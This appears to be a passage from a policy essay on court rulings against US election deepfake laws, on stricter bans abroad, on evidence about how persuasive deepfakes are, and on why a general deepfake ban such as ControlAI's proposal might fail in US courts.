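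In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned the Biden robocall. But he found AB 2839 far too broad. The law covered fakes that were only "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, even if they harmed no one. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, which is viewpoint discrimination. Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost. The judge also rejected the labels required on satire, because they would "kill the joke".

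He suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to lies about when and where to vote, or one that let only the injured candidate sue. Even the first may be vulnerable, since in August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted a conservative group from a separate Minnesota law on election misinformation (Raw Story, *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court*, 2026).

The judge's faith in fact-checking is easier to dispute. He accepted expert evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, were already correcting false content on a large scale. But when the Brennan Center, a legal institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that the chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy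 theories. Chatbots may therefore be more useful to voters for checking claims than for checking whether a video is real.

AB 2655 failed instead because Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability, overrode it. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their reply in March 2026.

Hawaii's law was narrower than California's in one respect, since it covered only adverts that took a side on a candidate or ballot question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling. The state's expert said deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The challengers' expert answered that written lies are also convincing, memorable and quick to spread. The judge thought that corrections and voter education were workable alternatives, and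 that the law was too vague because officials would have to guess whether a fake risked changing votes.

The Montana case shows why that vagueness matters. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out mailers showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Different readers could see such a picture as a lie about the candidates' views, an exaggeration of them or mockery. The state's regulator handled complaints about the mailers during the primary but decided they were satire only on the eve of the court hearing (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026)). *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the judge still thought Bartel had good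 reason to fear prosecution. Her order protects only him and his committee, but it suggests that courts could block a labelling duty even though it is milder than a ban, especially if it applies only to negative adverts.

Minnesota's law against election deepfakes has survived so far without a ruling that it is constitutional. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block it because one challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long and the other, Kohls, lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake in the case) (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). In a separate challenge by X, a judge rejected the company's Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes with intent to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its case, and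 the state has asked the judge to dismiss that version too, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

### Countries that ban more

South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. Before that period, campaigns may use deepfakes if they label them. Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in 2024, and a candidate who uses one can be disqualified or, if already elected, removed from office. Singapore bans realistic fakes of candidates, whether favorable or unfavorable, from the formal start of an election until the polls close.

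These bans avoid two problems in California's law because they treat praise and criticism alike and do not force satirists to add a label. But they do this by restricting more speech, which would make them even harder to defend in an American court. Supporters can reply that the bans are brief and leave every other form of criticism legal. That trade-off is reasonable where judges weigh free speech against fair elections, as many constitutional courts do, but American courts applying strict scrutiny start with a strong presumption against the state.

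### How many political deepfakes there have been

Researchers found far fewer deepfakes in the 2024 elections than experts had predicted. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls warnings that 2024 would be the "first AI election", with voters flooded by deepfakes. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 27 AI-made items that went viral during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

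South Korea's election commission acted on 388 deepfakes in the 2024 parliamentary election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election. Some of that increase probably reflects closer monitoring. The ban also covers deepfakes that would not fool anyone.

American campaigns adopted AI openly in the 2026 midterms. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, noted that many of the adverts did not disclose that they used AI. By 11 October the count had reached 220 adverts and $137 million, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, mentions defaced Bibles,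 upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

These figures count AI-made adverts whether or not they are deceptive, and few viewers would take the board game for a real product. The figures don't show whether the adverts changed any votes, but they do show that much of the political use of AI now comes from identifiable campaigns, which have lawyers and money and could obey a disclosure rule. California already had a separate disclosure rule for candidates and political committees, which stayed in force when the judge first blocked AB 2839.

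### Whether they persuade more than other lies

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested 5,750 Americans with a made-up political scandal. Nearly half of those who saw it in a deepfake video believed it, but so did a similar share of those who received the story as text or audio. In a Dutch experiment with 278 people, a deepfake of a politician lowered opinions of him but not of his party.

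Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from such evidence that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. A case from October 2026 supports their conclusion. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in real news outlets. The stories were written articles.

People who still worry about deepfakes reply that these experiments used older, cruder video, and the deepfake Barari and his colleagues tested did come from tools several generations old. This objection applies less to a 2021 study in which Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared genuine political videos with written versions of the same messages. People found the videos more believable than the text, but only slightly more persuasive. Perfect realism may therefore add less persuasive power than one might expect, though the study did not test invented scandals.

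A better reason to doubt the reassuring studies is that fakes are cheap to make, so a voter could see dozens over several weeks, each aimed at people like them. Most of the studies tested a single exposure, and none shows the effect of such a campaign. Small effects could also decide a close race. If a fake reached 200,000 voters and its target lost a net 0.5 per cent of their votes, the loss would be 1,000 votes, more than the margin in some elections for Congress. The evidence so far suggests that the warnings of 2024 were overstated, but it is too old and too narrow to show that the danger will stay small.

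### Why sexual deepfake laws have done better

The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota, Indiana and other states have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Some applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law anyway. Several features that helped those laws are missing from election laws:

- The victim is a particular person, and the harm does not depend on guesses about how strangers will vote.
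- The picture is usually a private matter that contributes nothing to public debate.
- Guilt depends on consent, so no official has to decide what is politically true.
- A correction cannot repair the harm.

This reasoning applies less clearly to fakes than to real pictures. A fake nude does not reveal a private fact, so a defendant can argue that the privacy cases do not apply. The loss of dignity and control is much the same, however, and federal appeals courts have mostly refused to protect sexual images made by editing pictures of real children.

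Laws against the tools are less secure. Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 for a ban on AI nudification, and xAI sued five days before it took effect. A district judge twice refused to block the ban, partly because xAI had waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court temporarily blocked it (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order does not settle whether the ban is constitutional, but it shows that courts may block even a law that targets sexual images and passed almost unanimously.

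### What this means for a general ban

ControlAI's proposed ban would probably fail in US courts where it applies to political speech. It would cover convincing fakes made without the subject's consent, and politicians rarely consent to being mocked. Satirists could avoid the ban by clearly labeling their fakes, but it would then amount to a labeling requirement, which Judge Mendez rejected for parody. Making model developers liable would restrict speech further, because a developer cannot tell whether a customer will publish a fake speech as satire or as fact, and its safest course would be to refuse every request involving a politician.

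Putting everything in one statute would also endanger its most defensible parts. Judge Mendez struck down all of AB 2839 because he could not separate a valid part from the rest. Separate laws on sexual images, fraud and lies about voting procedures would limit the damage from any one defeat, although each would need its own majority.

In Britain, where ControlAI began its campaign, courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates the right to free expression, but they cannot strike it down. Parliament could therefore pass a general ban, and satirists would be protected only by the exceptions it included.
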